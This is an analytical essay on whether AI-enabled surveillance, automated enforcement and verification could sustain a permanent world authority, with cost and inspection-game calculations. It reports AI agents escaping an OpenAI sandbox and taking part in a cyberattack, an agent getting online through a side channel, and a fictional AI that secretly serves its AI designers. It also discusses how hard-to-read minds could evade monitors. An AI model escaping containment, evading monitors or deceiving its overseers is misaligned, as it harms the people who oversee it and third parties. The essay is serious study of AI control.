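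At $10 an hour, watching one person for a year costs $87,600, and watching 8 billion people costs about $700 trillion, around seven times the output of the world economy. The price would have to fall by a factor of about 630 to reach $140 a person. The paper cites estimates that the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. The required fall would take about 36 years at the slower rate and about 11 at the faster one.

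Electricity might be a tighter limit than money. Each A100 draws up to 400 watts, so eight for every person on earth would need about 26 terawatts, roughly seven times the world's current electricity production. An authority would need far more efficient chips or many more power stations.

Less detailed monitoring would be much cheaper at 2026 prices. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, estimates the cost of having AI look at the footage from all 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. He assumes one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (a token is the small unit of data AI companies charge for) and a price of 10 cents per million tokens. The total is about $30 billion a year, or $315 per camera. At that rate, analysing footage from one camera for each of 8 billion people would cost about $2.5 trillion a year, around 2 percent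 of world output. The price would have to fall by only a little more than half to reach Bostrom's $140.

| Kind of watching | Cost per person per year | Cost for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Price supposed by Bostrom | $140 | $1.1 trillion |
| One frame every ten seconds, at the price used by Patel | $315 | $2.5 trillion |
| One frame every second, at the same price | $3,150 | $25 trillion |
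| Constant human-level AI, at the 2022 price in *AGI and Lock-in* | $87,600 | $700 trillion |

The last row differs from the others mostly because of how much computing is used per hour of footage. Patel's estimate is 3.6 cents an hour, which is enough for a quick description of an image but probably not enough to work out why a chemist has changed suppliers. His estimate also leaves out the cameras, the network and any audio.

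Patel says the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold each year. If that continued, the cost of constant human-level monitoring would fall from $87,600 to $140 per person in less than three years. But this rate applies to a fixed level of ability. An authority that had to match the most capable AI available to defectors would need to buy more capable AI each year, so its costs might not fall at all.

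AI surveillance might also be able to cover much less. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a dominant institution would need to control only access to military power, escape into unclaimed parts of space, and possibly the spread of some ideas. An authority meant to restrain competitive selection would also have to control the copying of digital minds. Weapons programmes, spacecraft and large populations of digital minds need equipment that is harder to hide than a conversation, so much of the surveillance could focus on factories, launch sites and data centres. The paper's main uncertainty is about hacking, which needs little equipment and could do worldwide damage if power were sufficiently centralised.

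### Rare plotters and false alarms

An authority that could afford to watch everyone would still have to pick out the few people planning mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit it if it were easy and could not be deterred. Suppose that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people, or 8,000, is such a plotter, and that AI flags 99 percent of plotters and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 7,920 plotters and misses 80, but it also flags about 8 million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a plotter.

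An alarm like this raises the chance that a flagged person is a plotter from one in a million to one in a thousand, which is useful but nowhere near enough to justify an arrest. Bostrom imagines that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even by that extreme standard, follow-up checks would have to clear nine in ten of the 8 million innocent people flagged. Imprisoning only one innocent person for every hundred plotters would require clearing all but about 80 of the 8 million, while letting almost no plotters go.

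Several checks in a row could do this if their errors were unrelated. A second check as accurate as the first would leave about 8,000 innocent people and 7,840 plotters flagged. A third would leave 8 innocent people and 7,760 plotters, but by then 240 plotters would have escaped, three times as many as after the first check. The errors are likely to be related, however. The second check would probably flag a farmer with a shed full of fertiliser for the same reason as the first.

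As another check, Bostrom suggests that the system show an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens and send it to the authorities if at least 10 think it deserves investigation. If each citizen has a 5 percent chance of wrongly voting to investigate an innocent person, and they err independently, the check clears about 97 percent of the innocent people and reduces the 8 million false alarms to about 230,000. If 30 percent of citizens can recognise a real plot, the check almost never misses it. It would usually miss a plot that only an expert could recognise.

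Relatively few people could review the alarms. If the system produced 8 million false alarms a day and each took an officer ten minutes, about 170,000 officers on eight-hour shifts could handle them. That is less than twice the Stasi's staff, for a population nearly 500 times larger. More thorough AI could also do the follow-up. Assigning a full-time human-level AI to each of 8 million flagged people would cost about $700 billion a year at the 2022 price, or less than 1 percent of world output. An authority could therefore use cheap AI on everyone and expensive AI only on the people flagged, but the expensive AI would then never examine plotters whom the cheap AI had missed.

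Those missed plotters are the greater danger to a permanent authority. In the formula h = a × m × u, suppose each of the 8,000 plotters makes one serious attempt a year (a = 8,000) and the authority misses 1 percent of them (m = 0.01). Then 80 attempts get through each year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the authority would have to undo the damage from all but about one in 115 million of those attempts. Better ways to undo damage might help, but the authority would probably also need to miss a much smaller share of the plotters.

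*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a serious attempt to overthrow a dominant institution would probably take a long series of actions, many of them obviously dangerous, which would give an authority many chances to detect it. If a plot has five such steps and the authority has an independent 90 percent chance of noticing each one, it would miss only one plot in 100,000. At that rate, 8,000 attempts a year would produce one miss about every 12 years. This calculation assumes that the five chances are independent. A plotter who has learned what the system ignores can avoid notice at every step, in which case five chances to detect the plot are little better than one.

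Some kinds of defection would be much more common than mass murder. If one person in a thousand secretly ran unlicensed digital workers for profit, the same test would flag 7.9 million of them and 8 million innocent people, and would miss 80,000 defectors. About half the alarms would be correct, a much higher share than for mass murder, but there would be many more defectors to stop, and some of their operations could grow.

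Surveillance could also change the number of plotters. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the share of people who want destruction as fixed. He argues that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant fraction of people, and that even well-intentioned surveillance and policing might radicalise more. If a new system cut the share of attempts missed from 3 percent to 1 percent but tripled the number of plotters, just as many attempts would succeed. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be. But a and m might well be linked, and an estimate that lowers m while keeping a fixed may be too optimistic.

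### What surveillance by states has achieved

The most detailed evidence on AI surveillance in use comes from China. *Ai-Tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local unrest led officials to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The study used 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports from around the world, and almost 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, as TerraDaily reports. MIT's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes a cycle in which the technology suppresses dissent and increases the country's capacity for innovation.

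This is good evidence that AI can help a government keep control. But the database includes only incidents that reached the news, so censorship could make unrest appear to fall by more than it did. The data also predate AI that can answer open-ended questions about video, so they may understate what a state could do now.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 focus more on what governments could do with AI surveillance than on its results. Patel argues that mass surveillance is already largely legal in the United States, because the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches does not cover data that people have given to banks, phone companies and internet providers. In his view, the practical obstacle was a shortage of staff, which AI removes, leaving only a political norm. That norm appears to be under pressure. nralston's *Always Watching* recounts that the Pentagon labelled the AI company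 Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to loosen two restrictions on its AI, one of which forbids mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was over what a supplier may forbid, so it is not evidence that the government was carrying out such surveillance, or of how well it would work.

We could learn little about rare and skilled defectors even from very strong evidence about unrest. Protests need many participants and take place in public, and most people stay at home if they expect the police to identify them. A system can therefore suppress protest without being very accurate, as long as people believe in it. Jedlitschka similarly says that the Stasi's power rested on the myth that it was everywhere. But a system would have to detect a defector who works alone, prepares for years and does not fear punishment. To show that AI could do this, researchers would need to know how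 many such people a system had missed, which is difficult because successful defectors usually stay hidden.

An authority could partly get around this difficulty by hiring skilled teams to plan harmless imitations of serious attacks, without telling the people who run the surveillance, and counting how many the system caught. If it caught all of 300 such attempts, the authority could be about 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 1 percent of attempts of that kind. Showing that it missed fewer than one in a million would take about 3 million imitations, and even then the test would not cover methods the teams had not thought of.

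### Watching digital minds

Digital minds are in some ways much easier to watch than people. A tag can record a person's words and actions but not their intentions, whereas the operator of a digital mind can record every step of its computation. If the program always produces the same result from the same initial state and inputs, the operator can store just those and run it again later. An investigator who discovered a new method of cheating could then search old records for earlier cases. This would make m smaller for new attempts and might make u smaller for old ones, because the authority could find a missed breach before it grew.

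Follow-up checks could also be far more thorough. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how testers might hold thousands of conversations with separate copies of the same mind, in stressful and relaxed conditions, while monitoring the computation for signs of dishonesty. Nobody can question a human suspect this way. If the copies were conscious, this testing could be cruel.

Digital minds would be hard to watch because of their speed, their numbers and the difficulty of interpreting them. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human would do almost three years of thinking in a day, so a human officer could not keep up. Only other AI systems could watch it, and they would need computing power too. Assigning one AI to watch each human would take a shrinking share of computing power as the total grows, because the number of humans is limited. But if every digital mind has a watcher of similar size,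 the watchers will always take half of all computing power. One watcher for every hundred minds would take about 1 percent, but each mind would then get only a hundredth of a watcher's attention.

Random inspection could make up for some of this. If the authority examined a random 1 percent of all running minds each month, it would have a 99 percent chance of missing a single illegal mind that month, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing every member of a group of 1,000. Random inspection is therefore good at catching a lineage that multiplies, which is the breach that matters most for competitive selection. It works only if the authority knows about the machines the minds run on and can recognise an illegal mind when it examines one. Defectors might be able to hide the machines or disguise the minds.

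Recognising one may be hard, because a complete record of a computation does not explain it. Today's AI systems consist of billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that a team at OpenAI came to understand a small part of one such system in great detail, but only with a lot of work. The paper predicts that AI will automate much of this work, and argues that an institution willing to pay for it could probably develop highly transparent advanced AI.

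That judgement applies to systems an institution chooses for itself, partly because they are easy to read. Defectors would prefer systems that are hard to read. The authority could respond by making it an offence to run a mind that nobody can interpret. Inspectors would then only need to tell whether they understood a mind, rather than having to understand every one. This rule would be easier to enforce, but it would ban useful designs that are hard to read, and it would fail if a mind could look readable while doing part of its thinking in a form that inspectors misread.

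### Monitoring that reveals only violations

A surveillance system can limit what officials see. Bostrom's tags automatically blur intimate parts of the body, and the system can hide faces and names until investigators need them. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen goes much further and asks whether a society could have "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, some mathematical and some practical. He presents this as an idea for others to develop, not a working design.

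One way to build such a system is to analyse the data close to where it is collected. The authority publishes the exact program that checks for violations, so that anyone can see what it looks for. A sealed device runs the program on the private record, such as a tag's video or a data centre's log. It reports only whether it has found a violation, and erases the record or keeps it encrypted. Cryptography can provide some of the guarantees. For example, a zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The owner of a data centre could use one to prove that its log records no more than the permitted number of digital minds, without revealing what they were thinking about.

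AI makes this approach more practical because software can examine a record and then erase what it learned, which a human officer cannot do. In Bostrom's system, an officer sees the feed whenever the AI flags it as suspicious. With a sealed device, another AI could also do the follow-up checks, and a person would see the record only after several checks had failed to clear it.

How many people keep their privacy would depend on the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, one check alone would expose 8 million innocent people a year, and three independent checks would expose 8. Protecting privacy is therefore another reason for an authority to want accurate checks, but it also makes them harder to improve, because engineers who never see the original records have trouble finding out which alarms were wrong and have almost no way of learning about violations the system missed. The mathematical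 guarantees also apply only once the data are inside the device, so a proof can show that the program ran correctly on a log, but not that the log covers every machine in the building.

Whoever controls the published program decides what counts as a violation, and could one day include political dissent. People have tried little to prevent such abuse, which encourages Nielsen because he thinks there must be obvious improvements that nobody has made. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no competition, and few have divided the work among organisations with different motives.

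The approach also suits some rules much better than others. It is easy to write a program for a limit on the number of copies a company may run, but much harder to write one for a rule that digital workers must have real leisure, because a company could pass any simple test with workers that play music all evening and don't care about it.

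## Automated enforcement without human enforcers

The second premise is that the authority can stop the defections it detects. It could use deterrence, punishing defectors afterwards so that others expect to lose by breaking the rules, or prevention, stepping in before the act does any damage.

In the formula h = a × m × u, deterrence lowers a, because fewer people try, while prevention lowers m, as long as m counts every attempt the authority fails to stop in time, including those it detected. An authority that detected 9,999 attempts in 10,000 but reached only 99 percent of them in time would still fail to stop about 1 in 100, and better surveillance would hardly reduce that share.

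### When the threat of punishment is enough

Suppose a firm can earn g by secretly running unlicensed digital workers. If inspectors catch it, it loses those earnings and ends up worse off by F than if it had obeyed. If p is the chance that they catch it, the firm can expect (1 − p)g − pF from cheating. Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which means

p ≥ g/(g + F)

With a gain of 1 million and a penalty of 9 million, a 10 percent chance of detection is enough for deterrence. Detection can also be slow, since inspectors can still collect the fine if an audit finds the workers three years later.

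The penalty cannot exceed what the offender has to lose. If the firm is worth only 1 million, the inspectors need a 50 percent chance of catching it. An authority could increase what operators have to lose by requiring a large deposit from each of them. Some digital minds would be harder to deter, because a copy that cares only about the success of its lineage loses little when enforcers delete it.

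If a group overthrows the authority, nobody is left to punish it, so detection matters only if it comes before the plotters finish. They may also stand to gain far more than they could lose. If the gain g is 1,000 times the penalty F, the authority needs a 99.9 percent chance of catching them in time to deter the plot. No punishment would deter the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". For them F is effectively zero, so p has to be 1 and the authority has to stop every attempt.

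Bostrom calls this capacity preventive policing, which combines real-time surveillance with interception. He particularly has in mind acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Rules against fast copying might never have that much support, especially if most of the population were digital minds that wanted to copy themselves.

An authority can also prevent an act by controlling the tools it requires. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. Similarly, an authority could let people rent computing power from supervised data centres and forbid them to own large amounts of it. Enforcers could then refuse a suspicious job before it started, which is much easier than raiding a building.

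How quickly the authority has to act depends on the offence. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses inspections with a "critical time", the period within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its purpose. Suppose inspectors arrive at random moments and always find a violation that is under way. If the critical time is three months, about 28 visits a year give them a 99.9 percent chance of arriving in time. If it is one hour, they need about 60,000 visits a year. Human inspectors could manage the first schedule, but the second amounts to constant monitoring, and only machines could do that at every site.

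### Why inspectors relax

So far, inspectors have been assumed to inspect as often as deterrence requires. But inspections cost money, and an authority that rarely finds violations has a reason to inspect less. Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game. In the version below, all amounts are in millions, and the firm has the same gain and penalty as before. Each inspection costs the authority 1 and always finds and repairs any violation, while a missed violation costs the authority 20.

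| | Firm obeys | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Authority inspects | Firm 0, authority −1 | Firm −9, authority −1 |
| Authority does not inspect | Firm 0, authority 0 | Firm +1, authority −20 |

If the authority always inspects, the firm obeys. The inspections are then a waste of money, so the authority would rather stop. Once it stops, the firm cheats, and the authority has a reason to inspect again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both act unpredictably.

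The authority inspects 10 percent of the time, so it misses 90 percent of the cheating. At that inspection rate, the firm does equally well on average whether or not it cheats. The firm cheats 5 percent of the time, because at that rate the authority loses an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 by skipping an inspection, the same as it loses by carrying one out.

Harsher punishment does not reduce cheating. If the penalty rises from 9 to 99, the authority needs to inspect only 1 percent of the time to keep the firm indifferent, so it inspects less. The firm still cheats 5 percent of the time, and the authority now misses 99 percent of the cases. If an inspection cost 0.01 instead of 1, however, the rate of cheating would fall to 0.05 percent. AI could therefore reduce violations just by making inspections cheap, even if the authority were still tempted to skip them.

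The remaining violations disappear if the authority can commit to inspecting. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership, meaning that the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it before the other side chooses. In the example, suppose the authority commits to inspecting 11 percent of the time, whatever it finds. A firm that cheats then expects to lose 0.1, so it obeys. The authority's average loss is 0.11, compared with 1 in the equilibrium without commitment. It inspects only slightly more often than before, but the firm now knows that inspections will continue at that rate even if it obeys.

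### What automation adds to a promise

A government can promise to keep inspecting, but after thirty quiet years its successors will want to spend the money on something else. A program that picks sites at random and sends out inspection drones would still work the same way after a thousand quiet years. If would-be defectors can read the program and confirm that it is running, they have no reason to wait for inspections to lapse.

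This works only if the people in charge cannot secretly change the program, so the commitment depends on how well the rules are protected, which the fourth premise addresses. An intelligent system instructed to keep total costs down might also stop inspecting firms that obey, just as a human inspector would, because those inspections seem wasteful. To preserve the commitment, the authority would have to fix how often inspections take place and let the AI decide only how to carry them out.

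Random checks may depend especially on commitment. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models a principal who tells an agent what to do and can pay to check the agent's reports. If she can commit fully, her best plan includes inspecting some agents at random. If her commitment is limited, the equilibrium she prefers has no random inspections, so she inspects each type of agent either always or never. This suggests that a world authority without credible commitment might have to give up the random checks that make inspecting a large population affordable, though the model isn't about world authorities.

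If an automated inspector had a fixed yearly quota and defectors could count its visits, they could wait until it had used them up. The mathematician von Stengel describes the same weakness in a talk on inspection games, which considers someone who steals nuclear material in several stages to accumulate a target amount. By committing to a strategy, the inspector can induce legal behaviour, but only while inspections remain. Deciding at random each day whether to inspect would avoid this, though the number of inspections would then vary from year to year.

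Commitment also has a disadvantage. An enforcer who commits in advance influences how many people break the rule, but gives up the ability to adjust the response to what they have actually done. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, by Leshem and Tabbach, examines this tradeoff for cases where enforcement can repair the harm. Leshem and Tabbach note that earlier theorists had dismissed the possibility that the offender might commit first, on the grounds that nobody can credibly commit to an illegal act.

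A defector might use digital minds to make an authority reluctant to enforce its rules. Suppose someone secretly starts a million unlicensed minds that are conscious and want to live, then announces it. An authority that is free to choose might spare them, and defectors who expect mercy would do the same again. A program that always deletes unlicensed minds would deter most people, but if somebody tried anyway, it would kill a million innocent minds. A better rule might be to pause the minds and confiscate everything the defector owns. That would preserve a deterrent without killing the minds, but it would not deter a defector who only wants them to exist and expects the authority to run them again one day.

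### An authority that nobody can desert

Commitment does not help if the people who carry out the orders refuse. A human authority depends on soldiers, police officers, clerks and power-station workers, who can disobey or go on strike. Soldiers can also join a coup. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI could end this dependence for a "dominant institution", meaning one that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of AI systems that reliably share its goals, and tries to survive and keep its coercive power for as long as possible.

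The paper first considers whether people could undermine the institution by refusing to work. Since AGI can by definition replace any human worker, the institution's AI systems could command the army, gather intelligence, and produce the energy and goods it needs to keep going. A general strike would then be an inconvenience at most. The paper also suggests that global administration is possible, since China already governs close to a fifth of the world's population.

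People could therefore harm the institution only by actively working against it. But the institution could build enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber both people and disloyal AIs, so it could watch everyone who might be dangerous. It could also keep copies of everything important all over the world, so that destroying any one site would achieve little. When it noticed a mistake, it could change its methods to make the same mistake less likely.

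This argument depends on automation being nearly complete, not just on reducing the number of officials. If AI did 99 of the 100 jobs that keep the authority running but people still repaired the power lines, those workers could shut the authority down almost as effectively as a whole workforce could before. The authority could stockpile parts or train machines to replace the workers, but until then it would need their consent.

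AI systems that are not loyal pose a further difficulty, because a loyal AI may not understand what a much more capable one is doing, even while watching every step. The institution might therefore have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, possibly by forbidding everyone else to build anything better. This would be demanding, since a single breakthrough in a hidden laboratory could end the institution's lead before it noticed.

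The argument is strongest on strikes and mutinies, where it depends only on loyal machines being able to do the work. It does much less to establish how an authority becomes dominant, whether by agreement among the great powers or by conquest, or whether the machines stay loyal. Automation would also remove a safeguard, since people can desert a tyrant as well as a good government.

The paper also says that some tasks may not need perfect loyalty. Some systems could work under limited supervision, or several separate services could do the same job, provided they were unlikely to fail at the same time.

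### What the authority would have to prevent

In practice, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, a dominant institution might need only enough surveillance to prevent three things:

- anyone else building weapons of mass destruction
- anyone building an institution of similar economic or military strength
- anyone leaving for uninhabited parts of space without permission

A defector who succeeded in any of these could be beyond punishment, so deterrence would not be enough. A rival would need enormous forces to defend itself against a dominant institution, and in the paper's view these would probably be easy to notice even without much surveillance. Weapons of mass destruction might be much easier to hide. But according to the paper, any civilisation that wanted to survive would have to deal with them, so the need for this surveillance is not specific to a permanent authority. Unauthorised departure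 would probably stop being a danger once the institution had claimed all the space that others could reach.

The institution could leave most other behaviour alone, including most political speech. Human dictators censor their critics partly because those critics might win over soldiers and officials. If the institution instead depends on AI systems that nobody can persuade to change sides, critics could convince the entire human population without endangering the institution. It could therefore, in principle, be more tolerant than a weaker institution.

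The paper acknowledges two possible exceptions. First, some AI systems might stay loyal only if they never encountered certain arguments or information. The paper describes this as unlikely, but if it were true, the institution might have to keep those ideas from spreading among humans as well. Second, a technology that isn't a weapon, such as AI more capable than the institution's own, could still threaten the institution.

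Hacking remains the main uncertainty, because centralised power could make it far more damaging. If one control system can switch off every unlicensed data centre on earth, an intruder who captures it can switch off every licensed one too. The authority could guard against false orders by requiring several systems to agree, but an intruder could then delay a genuine order by blocking just one of them.

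The list also assumes that the institution's only goal is survival. An authority meant to restrain competitive selection must also enforce economic rules, such as limits on copying and protection for leisure. Many breaches would be ordinary offences by firms with a lot to lose, and a modest chance of detection and a large fine could be enough to deter them. But enforcing these rules would reach much further into everyday life than enforcing the three prohibitions, because inspectors would have to know how every employer treated its digital minds.

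### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

AI companies already use automated enforcement on their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), thousands of AI agents got out and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then strengthened its controls, announcing better security in August.

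On 20 September, another agent got online while working on a search task in training. It found that it could send questions to an outside chatbot through the service that translates web addresses. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The monitoring worked quite well, but the step from detecting the problem to stopping the run failed.

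OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards, including a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs, which OpenAI's *Control Room* presents in more detail. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system goes down. The halt takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into each program. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the delay arises because machines store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

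This is a large improvement on two and a half hours. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would have almost ten hours of thinking instead of more than three months. But the 35 seconds begin when someone or something decides to intervene, so in the September case the 12 minutes before the alert would have passed anyway. Halting a model's output also cannot recall a message it has already sent or stop a copy running somewhere else.

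Stopping everything when the controller fails is sensible for a research laboratory, which loses only some working time. If a world authority's enforcers also stopped, a defector could disarm them all by knocking out the controller. The authority would need some enforcers that could act independently for a while, and it would have to trust them, because nobody could stop them if they malfunctioned before the controller was restored.

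A company may not fully control even its own models. Stan reports that some experts doubt a kill switch would be enough, since large models run in data centres around the world, designed to have no single point of failure, and a company may not control all of them. A bill in the US Congress would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down, while another would leave control of the switch to the companies. Both would depend on the company being willing and able to comply.

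Halting an unwilling rival's models would be much harder. OpenAI decides which jobs its research machines may run, and its staff want the halt to work. Its own management chose to pause the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A rival power would not install OpenAI's controls, report its jobs or stop them on request. To shut down the rival's models, an authority would have to find every copy and cut power to the data centres, seize them or destroy them, perhaps against an army. The authority could have a switch like OpenAI's only if the rival's machines needed the authority's permission to run, and a rival that had not lost a war would have to agree to that.

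## Verification and a jointly built enforcer among rival powers

The third premise is that rival powers could agree to set up a lasting authority, or that one power could impose it. War destroys things that rivals could have shared, so both sides should prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it could expect from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational rivals sometimes fight anyway. Assadi uses two of Fearon's answers, private information and the commitment problem, to explain why coordination between states is hard. In a commitment problem, a bargain that all sides want fails because none can bind its own future conduct.

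### Why rational rivals fail to agree

Suppose North and South dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 5. Both know that North would win with a probability of 60 percent. North can then expect 55 from fighting and South can expect 35, so any split that gives North between 55 and 65 is better for both than war. (The figures are invented.)

If North then gains a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80 percent, it expects 75 from a war and will not settle for less. South still believes the old odds and will concede at most 65. North could close the gap by revealing the weapon, but then South might find a defence against it. Merely announcing the weapon would not help, because a country without one would make the same announcement. Assadi gives the real example of the United States, which would find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive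 a first strike without making those forces easier to hit.

The commitment problem arises even without secrets. Suppose both sides accept the 60 percent figure and divide the territory 60 to 40, but North's share includes ports and mines that raise its chance of winning a later war to 80 percent. North can then demand at least 75, which leaves South with 25 or less. South does better by fighting now for an expected 35. Both would prefer to keep the original split permanently rather than fight, and North would promise to keep it, but nothing would force North to honor that promise.

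Rivals in AI have both problems. Neither knows exactly how advanced the other's laboratories are, and a small lead might soon become a large one, so a split that is fair this year could look absurd the next. A permanent authority makes the second problem worse, because the parties must commit to it for good.

### Checking limits on AI development

Verification means checking that a party to an agreement is keeping it. If the agreement limits large training runs, for example, each side wants to check the other's computers without exposing its own military projects or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Assadi suggests that cryptography could let states reveal exactly the information a bargain needs, but he also warns that technology might help deception more than openness.

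The simplest check is to count chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. Serial numbers and customs records already exist, but there is no international register, and older chips would be hard to trace. Small errors would also matter. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them. If the missing 100,000 were as fast as Nvidia's H100, in about a month they could together perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for a "frontier model" in California's 2025 AI safety law. The same error would become more dangerous each year as the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls.

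Those 100,000 chips would be hard to hide if they ran in one place. With cooling they would draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can detect the buildings and the heat. Inspectors could then visit and count the machines. Inspection is the most practiced of these methods, since nuclear inspectors have visited declared sites for decades. But a visit does not reveal what the chips are computing, and a state could spread a forbidden run over many small sites.

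Inspectors need records to find out what the chips do, and Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to create and check them in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights it is working on, and the owner keeps a record of the training. Inspectors choose some chips at random, then rerun short stretches of the training to check whether the recorded steps lead from one snapshot to the next. If a forbidden run occupies 1 percent of the registered chips, examining 500 of them gives a better than 99 percent chance of finding one that took part. The method does not cover unregistered chips. It also requires a computer that both sides trust to rerun the training, since the owner will not hand its weights to a rival.

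The owner could do without that trusted computer by giving a zero-knowledge proof that the training followed the rules, but such proofs require a lot of computation. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and colleagues published Kaizen, a system that proves a network was trained as its owner claims. It took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network with 10 million parameters. The largest models are many thousands of times bigger and take a great many steps to train. Proofs of simpler facts, such as the total in a log of chip use, are much closer to being practical.

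Another option is to build verification into the AI chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes attaching a small processor to each chip and sealing both in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor, whose design would be public, could report how the chip is used and block jobs that break the rules, so it would enforce an agreement as well as verify it. This is still a design, and its hardest requirement is a casing that a government can't open undetected, even with the chip in its own building and years to try.

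*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines how such methods might fit together. It describes six largely independent layers: one built into the chips, two using separate devices attached to them, and three relying on people, for instance through whistleblower protections. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, but that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined cheating.

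The case for several layers of verification is strong if the layers fail independently. Six layers that each miss half of all violations would together miss one in 64. But a spy at the chip factory might defeat all three technical layers at once, and the other three would then miss one violation in eight. That rate could be good enough for a treaty between wary governments, which also have spies and can react to suspicion, but a permanent authority would need a much lower one.

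### Missiles and microbes

How well an arms control agreement can be verified depends heavily on what the inspectors are looking for. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. For 13 years each country also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. Missiles are suited to this kind of inspection because they are large and are made in a small number of factories.

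The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Jebari and Adler (2025) write in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that the programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from one of its plants and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only when scientists who had worked on it defected.

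A very large training run resembles the missiles because it needs a lot of rare equipment and electricity. Refining an existing model, or running copies of it for a forbidden purpose, is more like the microbes because the same machines also have legitimate uses. AI could be harder to monitor than either in one respect, because if AI systems do most of the work in a secret programme, few people know about it and there may be nobody to defect.

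The missile treaty also shows the limit of verification. The United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile, and Russia denied it. In 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty, which had been in force for 31 years. Better monitoring would have helped settle who was right, but no one had the power to make either country comply.

### Designing an enforcer together

Some promises can be enforced with money alone. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should first place large sums in escrow, which they lose if they break the rules. A deposit works when it is worth more than the gain from cheating. A power that expects cheating to bring it control of the world would sacrifice any deposit, and the scheme also requires someone to hold the money.

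*AGI and Lock-in* describes a much more ambitious idea, which it calls speculative. Powers that seriously disagree, but also have some goals that serve all their interests, could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems enough military capability to enforce it. If North later grew stronger, the enforcer would stop it from reopening the bargain. The paper argues that this might solve the commitment problem if AI systems can have whatever goals their makers choose.

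Assadi describes a smaller version, the "treaty bot", which is a robot that rivals build together to enforce an agreement between them. He takes the idea from Bostrom and Shulman. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses unification by treaty in a world with several powerful AIs, where ensuring compliance is a central difficulty. A jointly built enforcer also appears in *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. The leading American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty and design a shared successor, Consensus-1, to uphold it. In one of the two endings, the humans believe that the new system serves both countries, but it serves the AIs that designed it.

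The parties must first agree on the enforcer's goal. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an AI could spend a long time discussing edge cases with everyone involved, so the agreement could be far more detailed than a written treaty. That detail would prevent many later disputes, but it might also prevent agreement. Governments often sign vague treaties because each can interpret them in its own way, and settling every edge case would bring out disagreements that diplomats prefer to leave alone. A party can cheat at this stage by exaggerating what it needs, and one that expects to pull ahead can stall. Neither tactic does the other side much harm, since no one has given up any power yet.

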